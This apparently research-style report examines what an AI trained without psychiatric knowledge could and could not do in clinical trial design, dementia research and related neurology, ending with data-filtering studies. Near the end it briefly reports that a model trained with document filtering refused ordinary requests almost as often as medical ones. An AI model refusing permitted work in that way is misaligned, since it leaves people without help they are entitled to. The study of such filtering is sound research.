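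An AI that received only total scores could not detect this problem. Given unnamed item scores and side-effect codes, it might find that three items accounted for the whole improvement and that patients with code 212 improved most, which would be a useful warning. But unless it was also told that code 212 meant drowsiness and that the items measured sleep, tension and appetite, it would have little reason to single out this pattern from many others or to suspect the drug was simply making people sleepy.

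Reiter and colleagues point out that total scores can also hide a real benefit. Suppose a drug lowers suicidal thoughts by 2 points and changes nothing else. If the total has a standard deviation of 10, *d* is 0.2 and the trial needs 392 patients per group. If the suicidal-thoughts item has a standard deviation of 1.5, *d* is 1.33 and a trial using that item alone needs 9 patients per group.

Researchers have to choose that item before the trial begins. If they test all ten afterward and report the best, an ineffective drug has up to a 40 percent chance of appearing to work on at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰, treating the items as independent). To choose well, they need some idea of which symptoms the drug should affect. A system with unnamed items could predict which items the drug should affect only if it had data from earlier trials of similar drugs.

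### Why patients improve on placebo

Patients in psychiatric trials often improve a great deal on placebo. Reiter and colleagues cite a review of 252 antidepressant trials in which 35 to 40 percent of placebo patients responded. They also cite FDA data on schizophrenia trials, in which the average fall in PANSS score on placebo grew from 4.3 points before 2009 to 8.5 afterward.

A recent depression trial shows how large the improvement on placebo can be even when the drug works. Helus Pharma tested HLP003, a modified form of the active substance in hallucinogenic mushrooms, in 222 people who were already taking an antidepressant. After six weeks, depression scores fell by 19.5 points on the drug and 11.9 on placebo, as BioSpace reported in *Serious adverse events mar robust efficacy data for Helus' psychedelic*. The improvement on placebo was therefore about 61 percent as large as the improvement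 on the drug.

Some of this improvement would have happened anyway because, as in the narcolepsy trials, some people join during an unusually bad period. Regular conversations with attentive staff and the hope of receiving a new treatment can also help. The interviewer's hopes may also affect the ratings. Reiter and colleagues mention an analysis of anxiety trials in which clinicians' ratings showed larger placebo effects than patients' own ratings.

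Interviewers can also inflate the first score. Suppose a trial requires a MADRS total of at least 20 and a patient scores 18. The clinic receives a payment for each patient it enrolls, and the interviewer may want to help the patient get treatment, so the interviewer may be tempted to record 20. After enrollment, that incentive is gone and the next interviewer records 18. Both the drug and placebo groups then seem to improve. The trial also enrolls milder patients, who have less room to benefit from the drug.

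An AI could find evidence of this, such as many scores just above 20 and very few just below, but only after the clinics had enrolled the patients. Designers can reduce the problem in advance by not telling clinics the minimum score, or by having someone outside the clinic conduct the interviews. To think of these precautions, they must expect clinics and patients to respond to the pressure.

Other remedies have not worked well. In a placebo lead-in, everyone first takes placebo, and the researchers remove those who improve. According to Reiter and colleagues, meta-analyses have found this ineffective. Methods that reduce improvement on placebo often reduce improvement on the drug as well, so the difference between the two grows no larger.

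Even the narrow exclusion would affect this work, because social psychology and research on expectation help designers predict how staff and patients will behave. The middle exclusion would also prevent an AI from learning these lessons from past psychiatric trials.

### MDMA and the problem of blinding

In a blinded trial, patients and raters do not know who has received the drug. Blinding often fails when a drug has obvious effects. This problem, called functional unblinding, contributed to the FDA's refusal in August 2024 to approve MDMA-assisted therapy for PTSD. The applicant, Lykos Therapeutics, is now called Resilient Pharmaceuticals, according to National Law Review's *Tell Me What You Want, What You Really, Really Want*.

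In Lykos's second phase 3 trial, 104 people received psychotherapy with either MDMA or placebo. Scores on an interview scale for PTSD fell by 23.7 points with MDMA and 14.8 with placebo. Afterward, 94 percent of the MDMA group and 75 percent of the placebo group correctly identified which treatment they had received.

A simple model shows why this matters. Let *b* be the improvement that comes from believing one has taken the drug, and let p₁ and p₀ be the shares of the drug and placebo groups who believe it. Then

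observed difference = drug effect + b(p₁ − p₀).

The MDMA trial observed a difference of 8.9 points between groups. About 94 percent of the MDMA group and at most 25 percent of the placebo group believed they had taken MDMA, so p₁ − p₀ was about 0.7. That belief would have to improve scores by about 13 points to account for the whole difference. If it improved them by 5, the drug's own effect would be about 5.4 points.

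A restricted AI could do this calculation, but it would have no basis for judging whether 13 points was plausible. That depends on how people with PTSD react when they believe they have received the treatment they hoped for, and how disappointed they are when they realize they have not. Nobody measured *b* in the trial. The guesses are also hard to interpret, because a patient who feels much better may conclude that the treatment was MDMA. In that case, the improvement causes the correct guess, not the other way around.

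The FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 2 that the evidence had not shown the treatment to be effective. Besides blinding, the agency questioned how long the benefit lasted and whether Lykos had recorded side effects properly, and it asked for another phase 3 trial.

In July 2026, the FDA published its final guidance on psychedelic trials, three years after the draft (National Law Review, *Trip Advisor*, 2026). According to Mondaq's *Psychedelic Drug Trial Design Clarified In FDA Final Guidance*, the FDA now suggests asking participants about their expectations before they are assigned a treatment and again at the end of the trial, and asking how certain they are about which treatment they received. It also recommends balancing the groups for past psychedelic use, since experienced users are more likely to recognize the drug and expect it to help. For long-lasting conditions such as PTSD and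 depression, it advises measuring the benefit at 12 weeks, while the trial is still blinded (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

An AI could follow these instructions as a checklist. But the guidance also says results should be "strongly persuasive and robust across study endpoints" to overcome the bias from unblinding. Deciding whether a trial meets that standard requires estimating how large the bias could be.

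### Psilocybin

Psilocybin, the drug in hallucinogenic mushrooms, has the same problem. Compass Pathways is developing a synthetic version, COMP360, for depression that has not responded to other treatments. The company reports that two phase 3 trials and an earlier phase 2b trial all met their primary endpoints. The three trials had more than 1,000 participants in total.

The first phase 3 trial, COMP005, compared one 25 mg dose of psilocybin with an inactive placebo. After six weeks, MADRS scores had fallen 3.6 points more on psilocybin than on placebo. The second trial, COMP006, gave patients two doses. At week six, 39 percent of those on psilocybin had a clinically meaningful reduction in depression, according to BioSpace's *Compass to submit psilocybin depression drug for approval imminently after stock wobbles*. That percentage includes people who would have improved anyway, so readers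 need the control group's rate to judge the drug's effect.

The phase 2b trial provides some evidence about blinding, because it compared three doses in 233 patients. After three weeks, scores had fallen by 12.0 points on 25 mg, 7.9 on 10 mg and 5.4 on 1 mg, a dose with little noticeable effect. Many people notice the effects of 10 mg, so if recognizing the drug were enough to produce the benefit, patients on 10 mg should have done nearly as well as those on 25 mg, and they did not. However, a more intense experience could also strengthen belief in the treatment, so the dose response does not rule out an effect of expectation.

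Some researchers think the psychedelic experience is part of how these drugs treat depression. If they are right, a trial cannot completely hide the treatment from patients without also removing some of its benefit. An AI could fit a curve to the three doses, but it would need to know something about what patients experienced to see why the curve has more than one explanation.

Compass completed its application to the FDA on November 9, 2026 (Kuntz, 2026, *NDA Submission Complete*). It had expected a decision within one or two months under an FDA voucher program, but three days later Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the program. According to Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews*, a standard review usually takes 10 to 12 months, though the FDA could still give the application priority. When Compass announced the filing, the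 FDA had not publicly confirmed accepting the application for review.

The nonprofit Usona Institute has also applied for approval of psilocybin, for major depression more broadly, according to Psychedelic Alpha's *Usona Files Psilocybin for Depression NDA as Race With Compass Tightens* (2026). Neither Usona nor the FDA has confirmed the application, and Usona has not published its phase 3 results. The FDA has not yet approved any classic psychedelic.

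### What an AI could do with the numbers

Once a trial had begun, a restricted AI could still help with tasks that don't require knowing what the score measures. It could model how each patient's score changed from visit to visit, estimate how improvement varied with dose, flag clinics whose ratings varied too little or rose too sharply, and check whether the result depended on a few unusual patients.

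The AI could handle part of the problem of dropouts. Patients who leave a trial have no final score, and the result may depend on what the analyst assumes those scores would have been. The AI could predict the missing scores from earlier ones, then repeat the analysis with more pessimistic predictions to see whether the drug still appeared to work.

Choosing among those predictions is harder because patients drop out for different reasons. Zhu reports that about half of people with schizophrenia stop taking their medicine within a year. The reasons include side effects, returning symptoms and lack of insight (not recognizing that one is ill), which the PANSS measures with item 26. An AI might find that high scores on that item predict dropout, but it would not infer that a patient who has stopped believing they are ill might be getting worse.

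Rare events raise similar difficulties. The Helus trial had three serious adverse events that the company considered related to treatment: two cases of depression and one suicide attempt. The attempt occurred 55 days after the second dose, in a patient who had not improved. Possible explanations include the drug, the original illness and disappointment at another failed treatment. The safety team cannot distinguish these statistically from a single case, so it would have to examine the patient's history.

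### Can AI rate the interviews?

Several recent studies have tested whether AI can replace or check human raters. The best results come from structured interviews and total scores. Fodor and colleagues, who work for the trial-services company Clario, trained a small language model on 1,100 interviews from depression trials and tested it on 251 others. Its MADRS totals correlated at 0.87 with those of expert reviewers and differed by about 3 points on average. *LLAMADRS* (2025) found that strong open-source models, without this kind of training, had an average error of under 6 points.

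An error of 3 points is close to the difference between psilocybin and placebo in COMP005. The ratings can still be useful, because a larger trial can compensate for random errors. It cannot compensate for errors that differ between the drug and placebo groups, which are like systematic mislabeling in genetics.

In psychosis, Chen and colleagues used an OpenAI model to score 374 structured interviews with people at high risk of schizophrenia. The ICC was 0.73, compared with 0.70 between human raters in an older study. This comparison may overstate the model's performance, because Chen and colleagues used a form of the ICC meant for averaged ratings, and the ordinary correlation was only 0.58. On open-ended interviews the ICC fell to 0.42. *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* reports a similar ICC of 0.74 for the severity of symptoms in 678 interviews. The most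 accurate model it tested correctly identified 93 percent of people at high risk but only 58 percent of those who were not, mainly because the models tended to treat ordinary experiences as symptoms.

Good totals can hide poor scores on individual items. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic*, had nurses act out ten cases of depression and compared ChatGPT with experts on a 21-item version of the Hamilton scale. The ICC of the total score was 0.97 for ChatGPT and 0.99 for the experts. But ChatGPT scored only 2 items perfectly, compared with 11 for the experts, and it missed every case of weight loss. It sometimes gave insomnia a 3, although the standard scale stops at 2, and often added up the total incorrectly.

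Transcripts also leave out what a human interviewer can see. Chen and colleagues found that their model was better at scoring symptoms that patients described than signs that interviewers observed. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* compared models with 108 early-career clinicians on only three interviews, all simulated. The best models matched an expert panel on 72 percent of items, which put them at the 64th percentile of the clinicians. The clinicians watched video recordings, while the models read transcripts and often marked items that required observation as impossible to assess.

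*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) provides the strongest reason for caution. Lin combined 11 open models with different instructions and scoring methods to create 880 AI raters, then applied them all to the same 189 interviews. The choice of model explained 30 percent of the variation in scores, while consistent differences between patients explained 10.5 percent. Even among raters that ranked patients fairly well, two chosen at random disagreed 40 percent of the time about whether a patient screened positive for depression.

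Much of this disagreement arose because some models gave higher scores to everyone. Two models ranked patients almost equally well, but one would flag 24 people out of 100 and the other 80. In a drug trial, this constant error would cancel out when researchers subtracted the final score from the first, if the same model did both ratings. But it would affect who could enroll if the trial required a minimum score, and it would no longer cancel out if the company updated the model halfway through.

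Resetting the threshold for each AI rater with data from 40 patients raised average accuracy from 61 to 75 percent and halved the disagreement, but the raters still disagreed about one patient in five. Lin also found that a rater's internal consistency (how well its scores for different symptoms fitted together) was almost unrelated to its accuracy. A restricted AI could calculate internal consistency from unnamed scores and might wrongly take it as evidence that the ratings were valid.

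AI may be even less ready to check human raters. Fodor and colleagues tried to identify interviews that reviewers had judged to be badly scored. In a typical test set, their system caught about 8 of 30 bad ratings and wrongly flagged about 36 of 275 good ones. When it used human reviewers' scores instead of its own, it caught about 24 bad ratings.

All these systems had learned about people from general text before researchers gave them patient interviews. Chen and colleagues found that their model could not reliably list the scale's 24 symptoms from memory, so they put the full instructions in its prompt. A restricted AI could receive the same instructions, but it would be much less able to recognize suspicion or guilt in a patient's own words. None of the studies tested an AI without that ability. An AI that can work out how people feel from what they say has the kind of model of people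 that the exclusion is meant to prevent.

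## Does research on dementia and other neurodegeneration survive the exclusion?

Psychiatric trials depend on rating scales partly because depression and schizophrenia have no laboratory test. But doctors can test for Alzheimer's disease by detecting its characteristic proteins in the brain, the spinal fluid and now the blood. A restricted AI could therefore learn most of the biology and design drugs that remove those proteins. It would find it harder to judge whether removing them had helped, because trials still measure that by how well people think and cope with daily life.

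### What the biomarkers measure

In Alzheimer's disease, fragments of amyloid beta collect in plaques between brain cells, while tau, which normally stabilizes the inside of nerve cells, forms tangles within them. A PET scan can show either protein with a suitable radioactive tracer, and laboratories can measure both in spinal fluid. Plaques trap a fragment called Aβ42, so less of it reaches the spinal fluid, and its ratio to a similar fragment, Aβ40, falls. Levels of tau with extra phosphate attached, such as p-tau217, rise in spinal fluid and blood.

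Neurofilament light chain is a structural protein in nerve fibers that leaks out when they break down. Its level rises in many diseases, so it indicates how much damage is occurring but not the cause. *Guidelines for the use and interpretation of Alzheimer’s disease biomarkers* lists it as non-specific for this reason.

Even the wide exclusion would leave the molecular biology of Alzheimer's disease in place, because none of it is mental content. An AI could still learn which enzymes cut amyloid beta from its parent protein, why some inherited mutations cause the disease in middle age, and how an antibody marks plaques for the brain's immune cells to clear.

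### A biological definition

The 1984 criteria for Alzheimer's disease relied on symptoms, according to *Perspectives from Alzheimer's Disease Research Centers site directors*. Revisions in 2011 and 2018 gave biomarkers a growing role, and in 2024 an Alzheimer's Association workgroup published criteria that define the disease by its biology. *Revised Criteria for Diagnosis and Staging of Alzheimer's Disease* (Jack, 2025) describes the disease as a continuum that begins with brain changes before any symptoms appear.

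The criteria divide the main biomarkers into two groups. The first, Core 1, includes amyloid PET, certain ratios in spinal fluid and accurate blood tests for p-tau217. According to *The 2024 NIA-AA biological definition of Alzheimer's disease*, one abnormal Core 1 result is enough for a diagnosis, with or without symptoms. The criteria assume that a person with a positive amyloid scan also has tau tangles.

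Core 2 consists mainly of tau PET, which shows how far the disease has spread. *Insights into Biomarkers of Alzheimer's Disease* explains the four biological stages. Stage A requires only a Core 1 result. In stage B, tau appears in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. Tau in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, is moderate in stage C and high in stage D. A separate number describes the symptoms, from 1 for none to 6 for severe dementia. An AI under the wide exclusion could assign the biological stage but not the number for symptoms.

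The main objection is that many people with abnormal proteins never become ill. Brookmeyer and Abdalla estimated in 2018 that a 65-year-old woman with amyloid and no other sign of disease had a 29 percent lifetime risk of Alzheimer's dementia. For such a woman at 90, the risk was 8 percent, because she would probably die of something else first. The International Working Group, a rival panel of researchers, therefore considers such people "only at-risk for progression to AD", according to *Alzheimer's disease*, a review of current practice. After criticism of an earlier draft, the Alzheimer's Association workgroup stated that its criteria were not meant as specific guidelines for clinical practice.

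A restricted AI could adopt either definition. But doctors who find amyloid in a healthy person want to know whether that person will develop dementia, and an AI can learn to predict this only from data that record who did. A positive amyloid test also doesn't prove that amyloid is causing a patient's symptoms. Older people often have more than one brain disease, and depression or a sedative can impair memory. The middle exclusion would make it harder for the AI to consider depression as an explanation.

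### The new blood tests

The FDA has cleared four blood tests for Alzheimer's disease since 2025.

| Test | Cleared | What it measures | Minimum age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lumipulse | May 2025 | Ratio of p-tau217 to Aβ42 | 55 |
| Elecsys pTau181 | October 2025 | p-tau181 | 55 |
| PrecivityAD2 | August 2026 | Aβ42/40 and the share of tau with phosphate at position 217 | 40 |
| Elecsys pTau217 | August 2026 | p-tau217 | 55 |

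The second test is meant to rule out the disease in primary care. Patient Care Online's *FDA clears first blood test to rule out Alzheimer related pathology* reports a negative predictive value of 97.9 percent, so about 98 of every 100 people with a negative result did not have amyloid plaques. The newest test can help doctors rule the disease in or out, but the Alzheimer's Association (2026) says that no test can diagnose it on its own.

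All four tests are for people who already have signs or symptoms of cognitive decline. One reason is that a positive result means more when the disease is common among the people tested. Suppose a test detects 90 percent of people with amyloid and correctly clears 90 percent of those without it. In a memory clinic where half the patients have amyloid,

P(amyloid | positive) = 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90 percent.

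If healthy volunteers take the same test, and 20 percent of them have amyloid, the figure falls to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.10 × 0.80), or about 69 percent. A restricted AI could do this calculation if someone supplied the symptoms as a yes-or-no code, but a doctor would still have to decide whether to code a patient who keeps losing the car keys as a yes.

### How trials measure decline

Trials in early Alzheimer's disease usually use the Clinical Dementia Rating–Sum of Boxes (CDR-SB) as the primary endpoint. A clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows the patient well, then rates six areas from 0 to 3: memory, orientation, judgment and problem-solving, community affairs, home and hobbies, and personal care. The total runs from 0 to 18, and higher scores mean greater impairment.

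The ADAS-Cog is closer to an exam. Patients recall lists of words, name objects, follow instructions and copy shapes, and errors raise the score. It also includes some clinical judgments, such as how well the patient speaks. The maximum score on the 14-item version is 90.

Lecanemab, an antibody that removes amyloid, slowed patients' decline on both measures but did not improve their condition. *Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer Disease* describes Clarity AD, a trial that randomly assigned 1,795 people to lecanemab or placebo for 18 months. Average CDR-SB scores worsened by 1.21 points on lecanemab and 1.66 on placebo, a difference of 0.45 (95 percent confidence interval 0.23 to 0.67). The difference on the ADAS-Cog was 1.44 points, also in lecanemab's favor.

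Donanemab, another antibody, produced a similar result in the 1,736-participant TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2 trial. The primary endpoint was the iADRS, a 144-point scale that combines cognitive tests with questions about daily activities. After 76 weeks, scores had fallen by 10.2 points on donanemab and 13.1 on placebo. The difference on the CDR-SB was 0.7 points. Donanemab slowed decline on the iADRS by 22 percent in the whole trial and by 35 percent among participants with low or medium levels of tau.

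### Does 0.45 points matter?

The same difference can look very different depending on the comparison:

- 0.45 / 18 = 2.5 percent of the scale
- 0.45 / 3.2 = 14 percent of the average score at the start
- 0.45 / 1.66 = 27 percent of the decline on placebo.

*Disease-modifying therapy with lecanemab for early Alzheimer’s dementia* argues that the second comparison is fairer than the first because people with early disease score only in the lower part of the scale. The difference in points can also be converted into time. If decline on placebo is roughly steady, the placebo group declines by 1.21 points in 18 × 1.21/1.66, or about 13 months. The lecanemab group takes 18 months to decline by the same amount, so the drug delays decline by about five months over that period.

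The case for the benefit depends on what the ratings describe. *The search for clarity regarding “clinically meaningful outcomes” in Alzheimer disease* notes that half a point can separate slight forgetfulness from memory loss that interferes with daily activities, or slight impairment in community affairs from being unable to function independently in them. It also acknowledges that nobody has established how large a difference between group averages must be to matter.

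Critics reply that, as with antidepressants, the average does not show how the benefit is spread among patients. A difference of 0.45 points could mean that 90 patients in 100 avoid a half-point loss, or that 15 in 100 avoid a 3-point loss while the rest gain nothing. *How should the results of Alzheimer's disease treatment trials be communicated* describes the lecanemab difference as statistically but not clinically significant, because patients would not notice a worthwhile benefit. Andrews and colleagues found in 2019 that clinicians noticed meaningful decline after a change of about 1 point in people with mild cognitive impairment and 1.6 points in those with mild dementia. But these thresholds, like those for the Hamilton scale, apply to changes in individuals, not to average differences between groups.

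The drugs also require regular infusions and brain scans, and 12.6 percent of patients on lecanemab had brain swelling, usually without symptoms. A few people have died after brain bleeding or swelling. *Monoclonal antibodies against beta-amyloid protein (lecanemab and donanemab) should not be used* concludes that doctors should not prescribe either drug.

A larger benefit over time would strengthen the case for treatment. *Donanemab in early symptomatic Alzheimer’s disease* compares patients in the trial's long-term extension with an outside group who did not receive the drug. Eli Lilly, which makes donanemab, reported that the CDR-SB difference grew to about 1.2 points after three years. This is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison, because people who stay in a drug trial for three years may differ from the outside group in other ways.

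Both sides agree that the antibodies remove amyloid, but they disagree about whether the resulting delay is worth the risks. A biomarker cannot settle this, because the answer depends on what people can do during those months and how much they value it. An AI under the wide exclusion could calculate the five-month delay, but it would not have learned that someone might still be able to manage their own money during that time.

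### Can a biomarker stand in for clinical benefit?

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that trials use in place of the benefit patients care about. In the simplest case,

expected clinical effect = *b* × effect on the biomarker,

where *b* is the clinical benefit from each unit of change in the biomarker. Researchers can estimate *b* only from trials that measured both. Even a good estimate can fail for a new drug if it affects patients in some way that does not involve the biomarker.

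The drug verubecestat blocked an enzyme that produces amyloid beta and cut amyloid beta levels in spinal fluid by more than 60 percent. In a trial in people with early Alzheimer's disease, scores on the CDR-SB, which rates memory, thinking and daily function, worsened by 2.02 points on the higher dose and 1.58 on placebo. A trial that measured only the biomarker would have missed this harm and suggested that the drug worked.

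The best-known dispute over a surrogate in Alzheimer's disease concerns aducanumab, an earlier amyloid antibody. Biogen stopped two nearly identical phase 3 trials in 2019 when an interim analysis predicted failure. In the fuller data, the high dose reduced decline by 0.39 points in one trial and made no difference in the other, though it removed amyloid in both. The FDA's outside advisers opposed approval, but in June 2021 the agency granted accelerated approval, which lets companies sell a drug on the basis of a surrogate while they confirm its benefit. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) refused approval that December because nobody had established that the fall in amyloid led to clinical improvement.

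According to Citeline's *Aduhelm Shows Need For More FDA Transparency On Approval Decisions*, FDA leaders later argued that the lecanemab results would probably support their view of amyloid. The results showed that an amyloid-removing drug can slow decline, but they could not show that aducanumab had done so. Biogen gave up aducanumab in 2024.

Tofersen is a stronger case for approving a drug on a biomarker. It treats a rare inherited form of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. In this form, a mutated SOD1 gene produces a toxic protein, and tofersen reduces its production. In a 28-week trial with 108 participants, the main analysis covered people whose disease was progressing fastest. The biomarker, neurofilament in their blood, fell by about 60 percent on tofersen and rose by about 20 percent on placebo. Physical function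 declined slightly less on tofersen, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance.

The FDA approved tofersen in April 2023 because it judged, as did all nine of its advisers, that lower neurofilament was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. In an extension of the trial, people who had received tofersen from the start had lost 6.0 points of function after a year, compared with 9.5 for those who started 28 weeks later. Everyone in the extension knew they were taking the drug, but the result is consistent with the FDA's judgment. A restricted AI could have made the whole argument for approval, from the mutation to the toxic protein to the damaged nerve fibers, without knowing anything about behavior.

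Semaglutide was a much less direct treatment for Alzheimer's disease. People with diabetes who took drugs of this type seemed to develop dementia less often, and animal research suggested several possible reasons. Novo Nordisk tested an oral form in two trials, evoke and evoke+, with 3,808 participants, and announced in November 2025 that both had failed. *Efficacy and safety of oral semaglutide 14 mg (flexible dose)* (2026) reports that CDR-SB scores worsened by 2.3 points in both groups in evoke. In evoke+, they worsened by 2.2 points on semaglutide and 2.1 on placebo. In both trials, the confidence intervals exclude a benefit as large as lecanemab's.

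Some biomarkers did improve. In a smaller study of spinal fluid, *Efficacy and safety of oral semaglutide 14 mg (flexible dose)* found that p-tau217 was 10 percent lower on semaglutide than on placebo, p-tau181 8 percent lower and total tau 7 percent lower. A blood marker of inflammation also fell. But p-tau217 in the blood did not change, and GFAP, a marker of activated support cells in the brain, rose by 5 to 7 percent, whereas amyloid antibodies lower it.

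The spinal fluid results are too weak to test p-tau217 as a surrogate. Seven of 30 comparisons were statistically significant, where chance alone would produce one or two on average, but several measured closely related forms of tau, so they were not independent. The changes were also smaller than those with some amyloid antibodies, which have reached 25 percent. The average concentration of semaglutide in spinal fluid was only about 0.5 percent of that in the blood, so little of the drug may have reached the brain. The trials therefore show that a small fall in p-tau217 is not enough reason to expect a benefit, but not whether a larger fall would help patients.

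*AI-enabled drug repurposing in Alzheimer's disease* draws a lesson from semaglutide's failure for software that looks for new uses of old drugs. No algorithm originally proposed semaglutide, but it had a plausible mechanism and favorable patient records, the kinds of support that algorithms use. Knowledge of psychology would probably not have helped anyone predict the failure, so a restricted AI would have been at little disadvantage in choosing the drug. But only people with access to cognitive and functional scores could tell that it had failed.

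### What regulators accept

The FDA's draft guidance *Early Alzheimer's Disease* (2024) recommends selecting participants by biology while still taking clinical measurements. Once participants have detectable impairment, companies can measure both cognition and daily function. Before that, function has barely changed, so the agency may accept a convincing effect on sensitive cognitive tests alone, particularly if several tests show it.

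The FDA says that lower amyloid on a PET scan can support accelerated approval in certain circumstances. It warns against assuming that a surrogate accepted for one drug will work for another. It also wants trials to include clinical assessments even when a biomarker is the main endpoint. When lecanemab received full approval in July 2023, the agency did not declare amyloid a validated surrogate, according to Citeline's *After Leqembi Approval, US FDA In No Rush*.

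Psychiatric Times' *Strategy Confirmed With FDA for Phase 2b/3 Study of XPro1595* (2026) describes INmune Bio's plan to use p-tau217 and a cognitive test in phase 2b, then the CDR-SB as the only primary endpoint in phase 3. The company would use p-tau217, a biomarker, to help decide whether to continue, and the CDR-SB, a clinical scale, to determine whether the drug worked.

The EMA is more cautious about surrogates. In its 2018 guideline, it asks for evidence on cognition and function in people with symptoms, though it allows for a combined scale such as the CDR-SB in early disease. It does not accept a biomarker in place of clinical benefit. The agency rejected lecanemab in 2024 because it thought the small delay in decline did not outweigh the risk of brain swelling and bleeding. Later that year it recommended the drug for people with no more than one copy of APOE4, a gene variant that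 increases both Alzheimer's risk and these side effects. It also reversed an initial rejection of donanemab in 2025.

Choosing an endpoint will be harder in prevention trials, because healthy participants may take many years to decline. In October 2026 the FDA (2026) announced a neuroscience program that will begin with Alzheimer's prevention. EconoTimes' *FDA Starts Neuroscience Program With Alzheimer’s Prevention as First Focus* (2026) reports that the program will examine what evidence can show that a product prevents or delays cognitive decline. If regulators accepted a biomarker as such evidence, a restricted AI could design and analyze much more of a trial. Regulators would first need long studies comparing the biomarker with people's later cognition.

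### How other diseases compare

Research on ALS would lose the least. Trials can measure survival, muscle strength and how much air a patient can breathe out. The usual scale of function, the ALSFRS-R, rates speech, swallowing, walking and similar abilities. The wide exclusion might remove this scale because it could count as a behavioral measure, but the physical endpoints would remain. The main gap would be in research on the roughly one in ten patients who also develop frontotemporal dementia.

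Parkinson's disease is also partly accessible. Doctors can examine tremor, stiffness and slow movement, and a spinal fluid test can detect misfolded alpha-synuclein, the protein that accumulates in the disease. But many patients also have depression, hallucinations or dementia. Drugs that activate dopamine receptors relieve the movement problems but can cause compulsive gambling. An AI under the middle exclusion could design such a drug without recognizing this risk, just as it could design rimonabant without recognizing the risk of depression.

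Huntington's disease is caused by a repeated DNA sequence that is too long, but its symptoms include irritability, depression and poor judgment as well as involuntary movements. A common trial endpoint combines four measures, two of which are cognitive tests. Tominersen lowered the harmful protein in spinal fluid, but patients who received it most often did worse than those on placebo, and Roche stopped dosing in 2021. This was the same kind of failure as verubecestat's, even though the cause of Huntington's was already known.

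Research on frontotemporal dementia loses the most. People with the behavioral form may become impulsive, apathetic or compulsive, overeat, or stop caring about others' feelings. These changes are five of the six features in the standard diagnostic criteria, and the sixth is a pattern on cognitive tests. No blood test can yet identify most cases. Woolley and colleagues found in 2011 that about half of patients with this form had first received a psychiatric diagnosis, so doctors need to know both psychiatry and neurology to distinguish it from psychiatric illness.

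Knowing a genetic cause helps here too, but researchers still need to measure behavior. Some people with frontotemporal dementia have a mutation that halves their supply of progranulin, a protein that supports nerve cells. Alector reported in October 2025 that its antibody latozinemab raised progranulin in a phase 3 trial but did not slow the disease. The trial's clinical scale added ratings of behavior and language to the areas covered by the CDR-SB.

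The table lists the diseases roughly in order of how much they lose, with Alzheimer's included for comparison.

| Disease | What either exclusion leaves | What the middle exclusion removes | What the wide exclusion also removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALS | Genes, neurofilament, breathing, survival | Apathy and disinhibition in some patients | Cognitive tests and ratings of daily function |
| Parkinson's | Alpha-synuclein, loss of dopamine cells, physical signs | Depression, hallucinations, compulsive gambling | Cognitive tests and ratings of daily life |
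| Huntington's | The mutation, brain shrinkage, physical signs | Depression and irritability | Cognitive tests and ratings of daily function |
| Alzheimer's | Amyloid, tau, brain scans | Agitation, psychosis and depression | CDR-SB, ADAS-Cog and memory tests in mice |
| Frontotemporal dementia | Genes, neurofilament, brain shrinkage | Most of the behavior that defines the main form | Language and cognitive tests |

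The middle exclusion therefore leaves the main Alzheimer's endpoints intact, but it removes the knowledge needed to develop treatments for agitation, such as brexpiprazole, which the FDA approved for that use in 2023. However, psychiatric manuals list dementia, so a filter that followed them would remove the diagnosis of Alzheimer's dementia even under the middle exclusion. To keep it, the developer would have to exempt cognitive disorders by name, then decide what to do with the many dementia papers that also describe depression or psychosis.

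## Does removing one subject damage what the model knows about the others?

Removing psychiatry could damage the rest of a model's medical knowledge in two ways. The filter might discard text on other subjects, such as a dementia paper that describes depression. Text on psychiatry might also help the model learn those subjects, in which case even a perfect filter would do some harm. Researchers who removed medicine, viral proteins or material on biological weapons from training data found little damage to anything else. But psychiatry is more closely tied to neurology and pharmacology than viral proteins are to other proteins, so these results may not apply to psychiatry.

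### Removing medicine and keeping biology

Rathi and Radford trained models on text from educational web pages. The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns. They tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of other subjects. Of the subjects to be kept, biology was the most likely to be damaged because it is closest to medicine.

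A token filter has to classify each word in context, since "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program. Rathi and Radford first ran sample texts through an existing language model, in which they had identified 600 features that respond to medical content. They labeled a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active, then extended the label to neighboring tokens that activated at least one. They trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to filter the whole training set. The classifier's output differed from the labels on about 11 percent of tokens.

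To compare token and document filtering, researchers trained models with 521 million parameters on text from which they had removed between 3 and 50 percent of the tokens. They then measured each model's loss, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting the next token, on medical and biological research articles. When both methods raised the loss on medical articles by the same amount, token filtering raised the loss on biology articles less than document filtering did.

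The largest models also took multiple-choice tests. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored about as well as someone guessing. On MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects, token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no effect on other sciences or on subjects outside science. Rathi and Radford write that they saw no noticeable decline in any retained subject, so the loss in biology must have been close to the smallest the test could detect.

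The models then answered health questions that people often type into search engines, and another AI judged the answers. Token filtering made correct answers 10 or 20 times less common (Rathi and Radford give both figures). The models' replies to ordinary instructions were very slightly worse.

A clearer side effect appeared when Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained with document filtering learned this poorly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The model trained with placeholders instead of medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. This would give a developer who wants a restricted AI to pass psychiatric questions to a person another reason to filter tokens rather than whole documents.

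### Calculating the 7,000-fold figure

Rathi and Radford express the damage to medicine as a loss of training efficiency. In their largest models, it was more than 7,000-fold with token filtering and around 30-fold with document filtering. The calculation has four steps:

1. Train unfiltered models of several sizes, and record the computation each one used and its loss on medical text.
2. Plot loss against computation, with both on logarithmic scales, and draw a line through the points.
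3. Train a filtered model with computation C₁, and measure its loss on medical text.
4. Read off the line the computation C₀ at which an unfiltered model would have the same loss.

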